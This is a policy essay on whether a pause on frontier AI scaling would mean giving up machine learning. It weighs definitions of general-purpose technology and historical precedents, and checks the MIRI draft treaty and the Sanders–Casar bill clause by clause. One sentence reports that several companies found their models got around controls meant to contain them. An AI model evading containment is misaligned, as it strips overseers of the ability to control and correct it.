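# Pausing Frontier AI Scaling versus Forgoing Machine Learning as a Whole

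## The two claims about what an AI pause would give up

An AI pause is a halt that governments or companies would impose on the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Those systems are built with machine learning, which means fitting a model to data instead of writing the software's rules by hand. Spam filters, speech recognition and programs that predict how proteins fold are built the same way. Most of the argument over a pause concerns whether AI is dangerous enough to need one. People also disagree about whether a pause would mean giving up machine learning itself or only some products that do not yet exist.

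Supporters of a pause say ChatGPT would remain available but change less often. The campaign group PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it does not want to ban all AI. It wants to stop the development of the largest general-purpose systems, and expects almost all existing AI and most future models to remain legal. Holly Elmore, who founded the group's American sister organisation, goes further in *Pause World*, imagining people under a treaty who still enjoy the advances of narrow AI and perhaps finally get the cancer treatments they have heard so much about.

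Opponents describe the same policy differently. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but stopping it would have threatened progress in most others.

Put this loosely, both sides can be right, since one is counting what people have now and the other what they would have had later. To make the positions collide they need a common yardstick. The natural one is the value that machine learning would yield over the coming decades if frontier development carried on and no catastrophe followed. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time.) Measured that way, the two claims are:

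- The separability claim: governments can limit frontier capability while machine learning stays in use, and what stays in use keeps most of that value.
- The inseparability claim: most of that value comes from progress at the frontier, so limiting the frontier gives up most of what machine learning offers, however many products remain legal.

The separability claim fails if governments can enforce the limit only by restricting all machine learning, or computers in general. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes how that could happen. Training methods become more efficient and hardware improves every year, so people will eventually, perhaps decades from now, be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. Regulators would then have to restrict laptops or drop the limit. The claim also fails if enforcement works perfectly but the models still allowed are worth little compared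 with the ones the limit prevents.

The inseparability claim is false if frozen models go on producing most of the gains because firms keep finding uses for them and engineers keep improving specialised AI (systems for a single domain, such as driving). The two claims cannot both be true, but both would be false if frontier progress added little and policing it still required policing every computer.

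Two people could accept the same growth forecasts and still disagree completely about how much a pause would give up, if one compared the paused world with today's and the other compared it with a world that hadn't paused. An exchange in the comments under the electricity essay provides figures that illustrate this. The essay's author holds that, on simple growth models, AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth by an order of magnitude or more. One commenter replied that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still climb comfortably above 5 percent a year as people adapted it to robotics and other uses. Another participant was very sceptical of this, and neither figure is much better than a guess. The world economy has been growing at roughly 3 percent a year, so an order of magnitude more is about 30 percent. Ten years at 5 percent multiplies output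 by 1.6, and ten years at 30 percent multiplies it by nearly 14. If both figures were right, the paused world would grow faster than the world does now but end the decade with less than an eighth of the output it might have had.

The inseparability claim also depends on the length of the pause. A six-month pause mostly postpones benefits, so the claim is strong only against a long or open-ended one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. He thought it somewhat plausible that an AI pause would become indefinite.

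Not everyone who wants to stop AI would accept the separability claim. The essay *Stop AI* favours an indefinite global pause and also calls AI a general-purpose technology, one that people can train to do everything humans do. One commenter took the plan to mean dismantling the whole supply chain for computing power, which sounded to them like giving up on computers. Advocates like this can accept much of the critics' description and still want to stop, because their case rests on the danger of AI.

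### Making and running a model

A language model consists of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and a fixed sequence of calculations that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. During training, computers feed the model text in fragments called tokens, typically a word or part of one. They compare each prediction with the token that came next and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers make it one through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

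Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters. To go from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of its early language models, OpenAI made the model about a hundred times larger and trained it on more text with more computing power, but it needed no fundamentally new method. A guest on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* described this step as the same process with more computing power added, which is a slight simplification.

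Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to perform that many operations, while ten thousand such chips working together would need about 17 days.

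Inference takes far less computation than training. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of that one chip's arithmetic. (Real replies take longer because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.) Training uses thousands of chips because one chip would take five centuries, but running the finished model requires only enough chips to hold its parameters in memory. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on three or four chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

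This asymmetry is the technical basis of the separability claim. A training cap, meaning a legal limit on the compute used to train a new model, does not restrict the few chips needed to run an old one. There are three complications.

Post-training is hard to classify as either making a model or using it. *We're not ready*, another forum essay on pausing, notes that developers can get more out of an existing model without a new expensive training run. So if a pause capped only new training runs, ChatGPT could keep improving for some time.

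A few chips can run only one copy of a model. A company with hundreds of millions of users runs a great many copies, which fill data centres, so a limit on chips would restrict much more than a limit on training. One participant in the discussion under *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* understood most pause advocates to want a limit on chips, and pointed out that scarcer chips would slow robotics too, since robots also learn through heavy computation, much of it in simulation.

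A FLOP count measures the compute used to train a model, which is only a proxy for the model's capability. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) defended it as a good proxy, and it works well enough among models that use similar methods. But algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach a given capability with less training compute, weakens the proxy every year, so a fixed compute cap gradually permits more capable models.

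### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Senator Bernie Sanders later copied the demand into the findings of his bill against new data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The institute stated that the demand covered neither AI research as a whole nor systems already on the market. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that under the letter every model then in use would have stayed legal and "nothing would change".

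No major laboratory stopped. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten recounts that none of them would defend a six-month pause. Many expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above some threshold, such as GPT-4's training compute, and leave smaller models and new applications either unrestricted or under a regulator like the one for medicines. They agreed on little else, and differed even on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, who favoured a pause pending regulation, concluded that many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters had in mind. He also found that more people than he had expected wanted to roll AI back to before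 GPT-4, which would mean ChatGPT could not stay as it was.

The next large appeal had no deadline and no comparison with a particular model. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The organisers again assumed separability. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presented the alternative as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone leaves room for progress up to that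 point, though how much depends on where a law sets the threshold.

In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's condition that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development but left open when to use them.

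In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. In November, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, addressed a plea to everyone building frontier AI. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) states the separability claim about as clearly as anyone has. Ralston argued that the benefits of today's models are only beginning to spread, so the world can work on diffusion (getting existing technology into use) and on specialised models, and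 do without general superintelligence.

As of December 2026, frontier models do demanding software engineering, produce new mathematics and speed up scientific research. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, and several have reported that their models got around controls meant to contain them.

A pause that began now would therefore freeze AI far above the level of GPT-4, which supports arguments on both sides. The AI that remained would be worth much more than what existed in 2023, so a pause would be easier to accept. But all of that extra value came from frontier progress that a lasting pause in 2023 would have prevented. Someone who said then that the world could keep GPT-4 and lose little would have been wrong about the following three years, at least in software and mathematics. The record so far cannot establish whether the next three years of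 progress would add as much.

### Which precedents count

People also look for different precedents depending on how they describe a pause. If they describe it as giving up a general-purpose technology, one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts inventions in the fields that use it, then the comparable cases are electricity, the steam engine and the computer. No industrial country has renounced any of these, so people who start from that description tend to conclude that a pause is unrealistic.

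Precedents are easier to find for limiting performance within a technology that stays in use. The Future of Life Institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Manheim cited arms limitation treaties and the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy ozone. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* cites nuclear power and points out that growth and innovation continued in other industries. The electricity comparison challenges that reassurance, because if AI comes to drive most growth, there may be few other industries to sustain it.

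Choosing a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable, comes close to choosing a conclusion here. Comparing a pause to forgoing electricity assumes that frontier progress is the technology itself, while comparing it to Asilomar assumes that frontier progress is a branch that scientists can hold back while the rest grows. Even people who use the same case may draw different lessons from it. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that the history of nuclear weapons shows that pauses fail, since many countries built the bomb, while Manheim argued that treaties had kept the number of such countries down. Asilomar also gives little guidance on current proposals for a limit that would last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, because the Asilomar researchers resumed work after a short pause.

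## What counts as one technology, and when a limit amounts to giving it up

People who compare an AI pause to giving up electricity are borrowing the idea of a general-purpose technology from economics. Economists have argued over its definition for thirty years. They disagree about whether a technology that stops improving still qualifies, which matters to this comparison.

### The economists' definitions

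Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg established the term in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), taking the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. They gave such technologies three properties:

- Pervasiveness: most sectors of the economy use the technology.
- "Inherent potential for technical improvements".
- Innovational complementarities: when the technology gets better, the industries that use it earn more from their own research, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the core technology again.

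The complementarities form a loop in which better electric motors make it worthwhile to redesign factories, redesigned factories buy more motors, and the sales pay for research on the next motor. In the paper's model, each industry decides how much to invest in its own inventions based on the current quality of the core technology. If that quality stops rising, some inventions are still worth making, but the industry eventually runs out of them. This gives critics of a pause some support, though the model doesn't determine how long that would take.

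Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar gave a more detailed definition in *Economic Transformations* (2005), where a general-purpose technology is a single generic technology that people can recognise as the same thing over its lifetime. It starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses across the economy and many spillovers into other technologies. They counted 24 in history, a list that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman later used.

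The same economists returned to the subject in 2018. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, listed six characteristics:

- It evolves together with the technologies that support it, as when engineers use computers to design better chips.
- It enables inventions that would be impossible or unprofitable without it.
- Some of those inventions transform society and politics as well as the economy.
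- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide array of applications.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

Other economists have found the boundaries hard to defend. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships were on the list and screws were not, since almost every machine needs screws. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, rejected the requirement that a technology have no close substitutes. They pointed out that even electricity had one in gas, which competed with it for the household market in the 1930s.

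The label "general-purpose technology" is also a weaker guide to the stakes than people tend to assume. Bekar and colleagues apply it to the laser because shops, hospitals and astronomers all use lasers, but the laser fitted into the existing economy without the upheaval that most of the others caused. So economists could agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still disagree about how much we would lose by halting its progress.

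### Potential and actual improvement

All these definitions mention improvement, but some require only that a technology be able to improve. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote of the potential for improvement. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses the phrase "capable of ongoing technical improvement". *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity, AI and military strength, quotes the phrase "implicit in it a major research program". A technology can meet this condition even if nobody is improving it.

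Other definitions require the improvement to happen. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, write that these technologies "show continual improvement, refreshing the innovation cycle". *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists continuous improvement as one of three conditions and finds that AI meets all three. Bekar and colleagues moved in the same direction. Their 2005 definition referred to initial scope, while their later one describes a technology that "evolves in efficiency and range of use".

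If a technology needs only the potential to improve to count as general-purpose, AI still counts under a cap, because a law does not change what the technology could become. Supporters of a pause can then deny that they are asking anyone to give up a general-purpose technology. If the technology has to keep improving, a lasting cap on general-purpose models could mean that AI no longer counts, and critics would be right that, by this definition, the cap gives one up.

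They would still have to show how much losing membership matters. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of an invention that lacks this continuing effect. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, and growth fell back once the market was saturated, but output per hour remained higher permanently. On the stricter definition, frozen AI would have the same kind of effect on a much larger scale.

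The stricter definition is more useful for measuring value over the coming decades, since users get nothing from potential that nobody is allowed to develop. But a cap on training compute would allow some kinds of improvement. Baily and colleagues divide progress in generative AI into better methods for building and running models, better chips, and better data. Under the cap, engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run and train better models within the permitted compute. AI would then improve more slowly and in fewer directions, and neither group of definitions was written for this case.

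### Principles, families and performance levels

The 2005 definition also requires a single technology that stays recognisable over its lifetime, which is hard to identify in the case of AI. As a starting point, *The structure of invention*, by the economist Brian Arthur (2007), defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, built around a principle that uses some natural effect. Radar, for example, uses the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves. On this account, a technology is radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a new principle, and any other change is an improvement to an existing technology.

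A government can therefore restrict three different things:

- A principle, such as nuclear fission or learning from data.
- A family of devices that use the principle, such as reactors or large language models.
- A performance level within a family, such as how far a plant enriches uranium or how capable a model is.

People use "AI" to refer to a principle, a family of systems, or a level of performance. Machine learning is a principle, and it covers spam filters as well as chatbots. When people say they use AI at work, they usually mean one family, language models. "Frontier AI" is a level of performance. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition and that, on the capability-based approach, it marks a moving boundary. To fix that boundary, a law would have to specify a date or a number.

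Economists have not settled on one meaning of "the technology" either. Baily and colleagues observe that many studies have examined whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology, but few have examined whether generative AI is one. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, doubts that these models qualify, because they are not a single generic technology. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes AI as a composition of fields without precise boundaries. Anyone who says that a pause would give up "the technology" has to specify whether they mean machine learning, generative AI, language models or AI as a whole.

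Arthur's test favours supporters of a pause, because it treats a stronger language model trained in the same general way as an improved version of the same technology. Critics have a better case under the rule Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes in Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. In placing more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, he counted something as an invention only if it allowed a new capability, and left out tweaks to existing designs. Under that rule, a model that can prove theorems its predecessor could not might well get its own entry.

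Older technologies show how much depends on the choice, and also what the choice cannot settle.

According to Arthur, James Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's because Watt added a component (a separate condenser) and kept the principle. A law limiting engines to Newcomen's performance would have left the steam engine legal and in use at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but prevented most of what engineers later did with it. Arthur also remarks that an improvement like Watt's can matter more economically than a pure invention. So even if a pause on frontier scaling would not amount to giving up machine learning, its critics could still be right about how much value it would forgo.

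Bekar and colleagues deny that any one device was the critical invention in electricity. Dynamos, alternators, transformers and transmission lines belonged to an evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current. It is also hard to name a performance level that matters to users. American sockets supplied roughly the same voltage in 1930 as they do today, and most of the change since then has been in what people plug into them. This supports the separability claim, because inventors can keep finding uses for a core technology whose output stays much the same.

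Electricity's later gains came partly from continued technical improvement, not only from firms learning to use what they already had. The essay that compared an AI pause to pausing electricity chose 1880, before engineers had practical transformers for sending current over long distances. A freeze then would have given up far more of electricity's benefits than a freeze in 1930. *Engines of Power* recounts that factories gained most only after they gave each machine its own motor, which depended on better machine tools as well as on reorganisation. Economic historians often attribute the long delay before new technologies raise productivity to the time firms need to reorganise. One of them, Nicholas Crafts, whose 2021 study is the subject of the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, also blamed slow technical improvement and the gradual fall in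 equipment prices.

**Aircraft.** The turbojet works on a different principle from a piston engine and propeller, so Arthur counts it as a new technology. Banning jets in 1945 would have meant giving up one technology, the jet engine, and limiting another, the aeroplane. The ban fits both descriptions because a technology's parts are themselves technologies. A speed limit, such as the one the United States imposed on supersonic flight over land, restricts performance but leaves both technologies in use.

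Like the speed limit, most pause proposals restrict a level of performance, usually through a proxy such as training compute. "Giving up machine learning" is therefore a poor literal description of them, but as the steam engine example shows, such a limit can still mean forgoing large benefits.

### Pausing, capping and forgoing

A pause stops improvement until a date arrives or a condition holds, while people keep using the versions they have. A cap is a standing limit that developers may build up to but not beyond. Forgoing a technology means doing without its underlying principle or its whole family, including the versions already in use.

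The names of proposals can be misleading. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its plan a "Compute Pause Button", but it would prevent only training runs beyond a threshold, so it is a cap while it lasts. Some proposals only slow progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Besides a temporary pause, they include a rule reserving minimum shares of a laboratory's compute for customers (70 percent in its example) and published safety research (25 percent), a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research, and a ceiling of 1 percent a month per company.

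A cap also has to specify what it limits. Governments that wanted to hold capability constant, and not just compute, would have to keep lowering the compute limit as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI development and states that limiting only computing power or only algorithms would let AI improve "through the other".

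The longer a pause lasts, the closer it can come to forgoing the technology, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people use a technology in a fifth of the places where it could be useful, and adopt it in another 2 percent of those places each year, so that it reaches all of them after forty years. Without a freeze, engineers would also make each use 5 percent more valuable every year. A government then freezes the technology's quality but lets adoption continue. The table gives the technology's annual value at the end of the freeze, with its value at the start set to 1.

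| Length of freeze | Value with the freeze | Value without it | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.16 | 95% |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 3.3 | 61% |
| 100 years | 5.0 | 658 | under 1% |

During the century-long freeze, the technology would become five times as valuable over forty years and then stay at that value for sixty. People would lose nothing they already had, but the technology would end up worth less than 1 percent of what it would have been without a freeze. Even that would not amount to forgoing the technology, which would mean a value of zero in the second column and would leave people who relied on it for medical care without it.

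If the technology would have improved by 5 percent a year, a freeze keeps 1/1.05ᵀ of its annual value after T years. Since adoption is the same with or without the freeze, that share depends almost entirely on the rate of improvement. At 1 percent a year, a century-long freeze keeps 37 percent. The share stops falling once engineers would have run out of improvements. The claim that an indefinite pause amounts to forgoing the technology is therefore partly a forecast that large improvements would have continued for a very long time.

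A freeze that the government lifts after a year or a decade delays progress by that long unless engineers catch up, and some people die waiting for a treatment as a result.

How much is lost to an open-ended pause depends on how likely its ending condition is to be met. If the chance is 10 percent each year, the pause lasts ten years on average, and if it is 1 percent, a hundred. Two people could read the same demand, for example that development wait for broad scientific consensus on safety, and disagree about whether it is a delay or a permanent ban simply because they differ on how soon scientists could reach consensus.

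If Britain had limited boiler pressure in 1800 to what Watt's engines used, almost nobody would have noticed after a year. After ten years, the country would have gone without Richard Trevithick's first locomotives, which needed high-pressure steam to get enough power from a light engine. Even then, economists would have struggled to find the loss in the output figures. Mokyr, citing the 2005 book, reports that steam was a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830, and the IMF (2025) cites Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830. If the limit had lasted until 1900, Britain would still have had steam pumps and steam-driven mills, but no railway network like the one it built.

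A regulator who reviewed the limit in 1830 would have had good evidence that it was harmless, but would have been wrong about the next seventy years. The first few years of an AI pause may likewise be a poor guide to its later effects. This doesn't establish that AI will develop as the steam engine did, since many technologies with early promise never spread widely. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had much of the potential of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough.

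### Choosing what to compare

A forty-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with other forty-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners. Each group has a different death rate, and statistics has no rule for choosing which rate applies to this person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The problem is worse for technologies, because there are few cases and people usually know how each one ended before they decide whether to include it.

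In *No True Scotland*, the researcher Matthijs Maas uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which one side compares AI to electricity and the other compares it to nuclear weapons. Maas mainly discusses which past societies count as evidence about how technology develops, but one of his warnings also applies to deciding what counts as one technology. If a historian defines civilisations as the societies that developed certain technologies, the finding that all civilisations developed them is circular.

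The claim that no country has renounced a general-purpose technology is partly circular. Economists classify a technology as general-purpose only after it has come into wide use, so one that governments stopped early enough would never have qualified. The claim is still informative about technologies that were already everywhere. Language models are well on the way to that, so it is a stronger argument against withdrawing them than against limiting future ones.

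What counts as one technology largely determines which precedents are relevant. If AI is treated as a principle, the comparable cases are refusals of a whole field, and there are few. If it is treated as a family of technologies, bans on particular kinds of machine or chemical are relevant. If a pause restricts a level of performance, the precedents include speed limits, uranium enrichment limits and other rules on technologies that people still use every day.

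The same event can be classified differently depending on what counts as the technology. The Asilomar conference dealt with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. Bekar and colleagues treat biotechnology as a whole as the general-purpose technology, but they mention two economists who apply the term to recombinant DNA itself. By the economists' definition, the scientists who stopped their experiments before Asilomar had paused part of a general-purpose technology's core, while by the broader definition they had paused work on one branch.

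Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is emerging as a general-purpose technology and could also prove to be a revolutionary one. General-purpose technologies typically change societies gradually and unevenly, so a short pause would seem to sacrifice little. If AI also belonged to the rarer class of revolutionary technologies, that history would be a weaker guide.

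Maas's remedy is to admit cases generously and then weigh each on its own terms. For a dispute about what a pause would give up, four questions do most of the weighing:

1. **What quantity did the authorities limit?** It may be a principle, a family or a performance level, and the legal limit may be only a proxy for what they cared about. A limit on boiler pressure is easy to check with a gauge, while a limit on how useful engines may become is not.
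2. **How much of the value lay below the limit?** Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining a world without electricity in which people turn to the next best alternative, and then counting the products that disappear. The same exercise works for a limit if one removes only the performance above it. For AI, the next best alternative might be an older model, a specialised system or a person.
3. **What else did they have to restrict for the limit to hold?** A speed limit for aircraft needs no control over who studies aerodynamics. If a limit holds only because governments also control materials, research or ordinary equipment, those controls belong in its cost.
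4. **Where did the excluded effort go?** Engineers may move to permitted work, to another country or into secret programmes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares a pause in which a laboratory gives all its compute to customers with one in which the freed compute goes to safety research. Both stop the same work, but they leave the world with different things when the pause ends.

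## What current pause proposals would allow and forbid

Some recent calls for a pause, such as Anthropic's statement of June 2026 and the laboratory employees' appeal of July, do not specify which training runs would stop, so nobody can tell what the pause would still allow. Two proposals are detailed enough to check clause by clause: a draft treaty from November 2025 and the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

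### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body under them would administer the treaty. The drafters describe the numbers in it as best guesses. They measure chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

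| Activity | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Running an existing model | Allowed, but clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be at declared, monitored sites |
| Training a new model with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance and may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without a special exemption |
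| Further training of an older model, up to 10²³ FLOP | Allowed, with approval needed above 10²² |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Research on a single application, such as drug discovery | Allowed if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Research on better general-purpose training methods or better AI chips | Either monitored or prohibited, as the technical body decides |
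| Making and selling AI chips | Allowed between member countries, with tracking and possibly a yearly production limit |

The thresholds leave a fair amount of room for small models. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a developer could train a model with a billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens without telling anyone, or, with permission, one with ten billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Sixteen H100s would need about a week for the smaller job and two years for the larger. The drafters set the limit for unmonitored chips at sixteen partly because reaching the cap in secret with so few would be very slow, and partly because very few individuals own that many.

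The draft's definition of AI may even cover spellcheckers and image recognition, and the drafters concede that it needs refining. The definition would make little difference for most such programs, because their training falls below the lowest threshold.

Between the two thresholds, a developer needs something like a licence. Before training starts, the developer must give the technical body access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run, and either can refuse or demand changes. A German company that wanted to train a medium-sized model to read medical scans would need approval from officials of two foreign governments.

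The technical body could ease these restrictions by exempting safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. An exemption could permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. But the draft doesn't require the technical body to grant exemptions, and either the American or the Chinese government could veto one. Small specialised systems would be unaffected, but developers of large ones would have to request an exemption, even though supporters of a pause usually describe specialised AI as unaffected.

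### How a frozen model ages

The cap is below the amount of compute used to train models that already existed when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. The draft lets people keep the older models partly because anyone can download the parameters of many of them, so no government could recall every copy.

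The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum. Their draft is more lenient toward existing owners, since old models stay in service. It is harsher on newcomers in one respect, because a company without a large model before the treaty could not build one afterwards and would have to rent one or adapt one whose parameters are public.

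So for some time the best models allowed would be old ones. Their parameters would not degrade, but after a few years they would not know about new laws, new versions of programming tools or newly discovered side effects of drugs. Users could make up for much of this by having the models search for current documents and read them along with the question. The draft does not restrict such techniques, because they do not change the parameters.

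Developers could also make limited updates to a model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP allows about 170 billion tokens of further training. That is 1.7 percent of the 10 trillion tokens that such a model might have started with, but it is still more than a million books' worth of text, enough to teach the model several years of news and correct many faults. A model with ten times as many parameters would get a tenth as many tokens. The draft defines the limit for post-training runs but does not make clear whether several runs on the same model would count together. If each run counted separately, a company could update its model every year and perhaps improve it considerably; otherwise, the allowance would eventually run out.

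Models from before the treaty would remain the best until developers working under the cap caught up. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after one year. If today's best model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, matching it would take a little over six years. But the draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, and monitored training runs may use only methods on the approved list. The better those restrictions worked, the longer people would have to rely on the older models.

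The chips that run the models typically wear out within a few years. The draft allows factories to make replacements and to expand modestly for approved uses. But it restricts work on more efficient chips, which removes one of the main ways that running a model becomes cheaper. Its four categories of restricted research don't cover software for running existing models more cheaply, so work on that software would probably still be allowed.

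### When running a model is no longer harmless

The permission to run old models also has conditions. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is running an old model or training a new one, the owner has to switch the chips off. The technical body may also slow chips down, or limit the connections between them, to make the two activities easier to tell apart. Apart from these limits, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

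A more serious difficulty is that the draft assesses models as of August 2025. It says that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. Once a model could do substantial AI research itself, or cause a catastrophe in use, the draft says governments would have to control inference as well as training. It says such controls would probably be more invasive and might be unworkable.

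Since then, leading companies have come to believe that they may be close to automating AI research. If governments adopted the 2025 draft unchanged today, the kind of model that its authors thought might need controls would stay in general use. Governments could monitor what people ask the newest models to do, or withdraw those models and keep older ones, but either would take away something that the draft let people keep. Supporters of a pause could fairly reply that this is a reason to act earlier. It also means that the draft's allowance for inference was a judgement about the models of 2025 and does not automatically apply to later ones.

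Companies in countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips, because under the draft, members would refuse such sales by default. These companies could still rent chips or use models over the internet unless the coalition also blocked remote access.

The drafters acknowledge that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" but argue that the risk of racing ahead is worse.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

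In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to committee. On its own, a construction halt would do almost the reverse of what the separability claim describes. Companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres, but would find it harder to serve more users without additional space.

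His September bill, with Casar, targets the models themselves. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its two main restrictions: a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, and a temporary pause on work on advanced AI. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is "fully staffed" and has issued its rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department.

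Developers would also have to submit their plans before starting and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would mark where the pause applies and, later, where licensing begins, rather than serve as a permanent cap.

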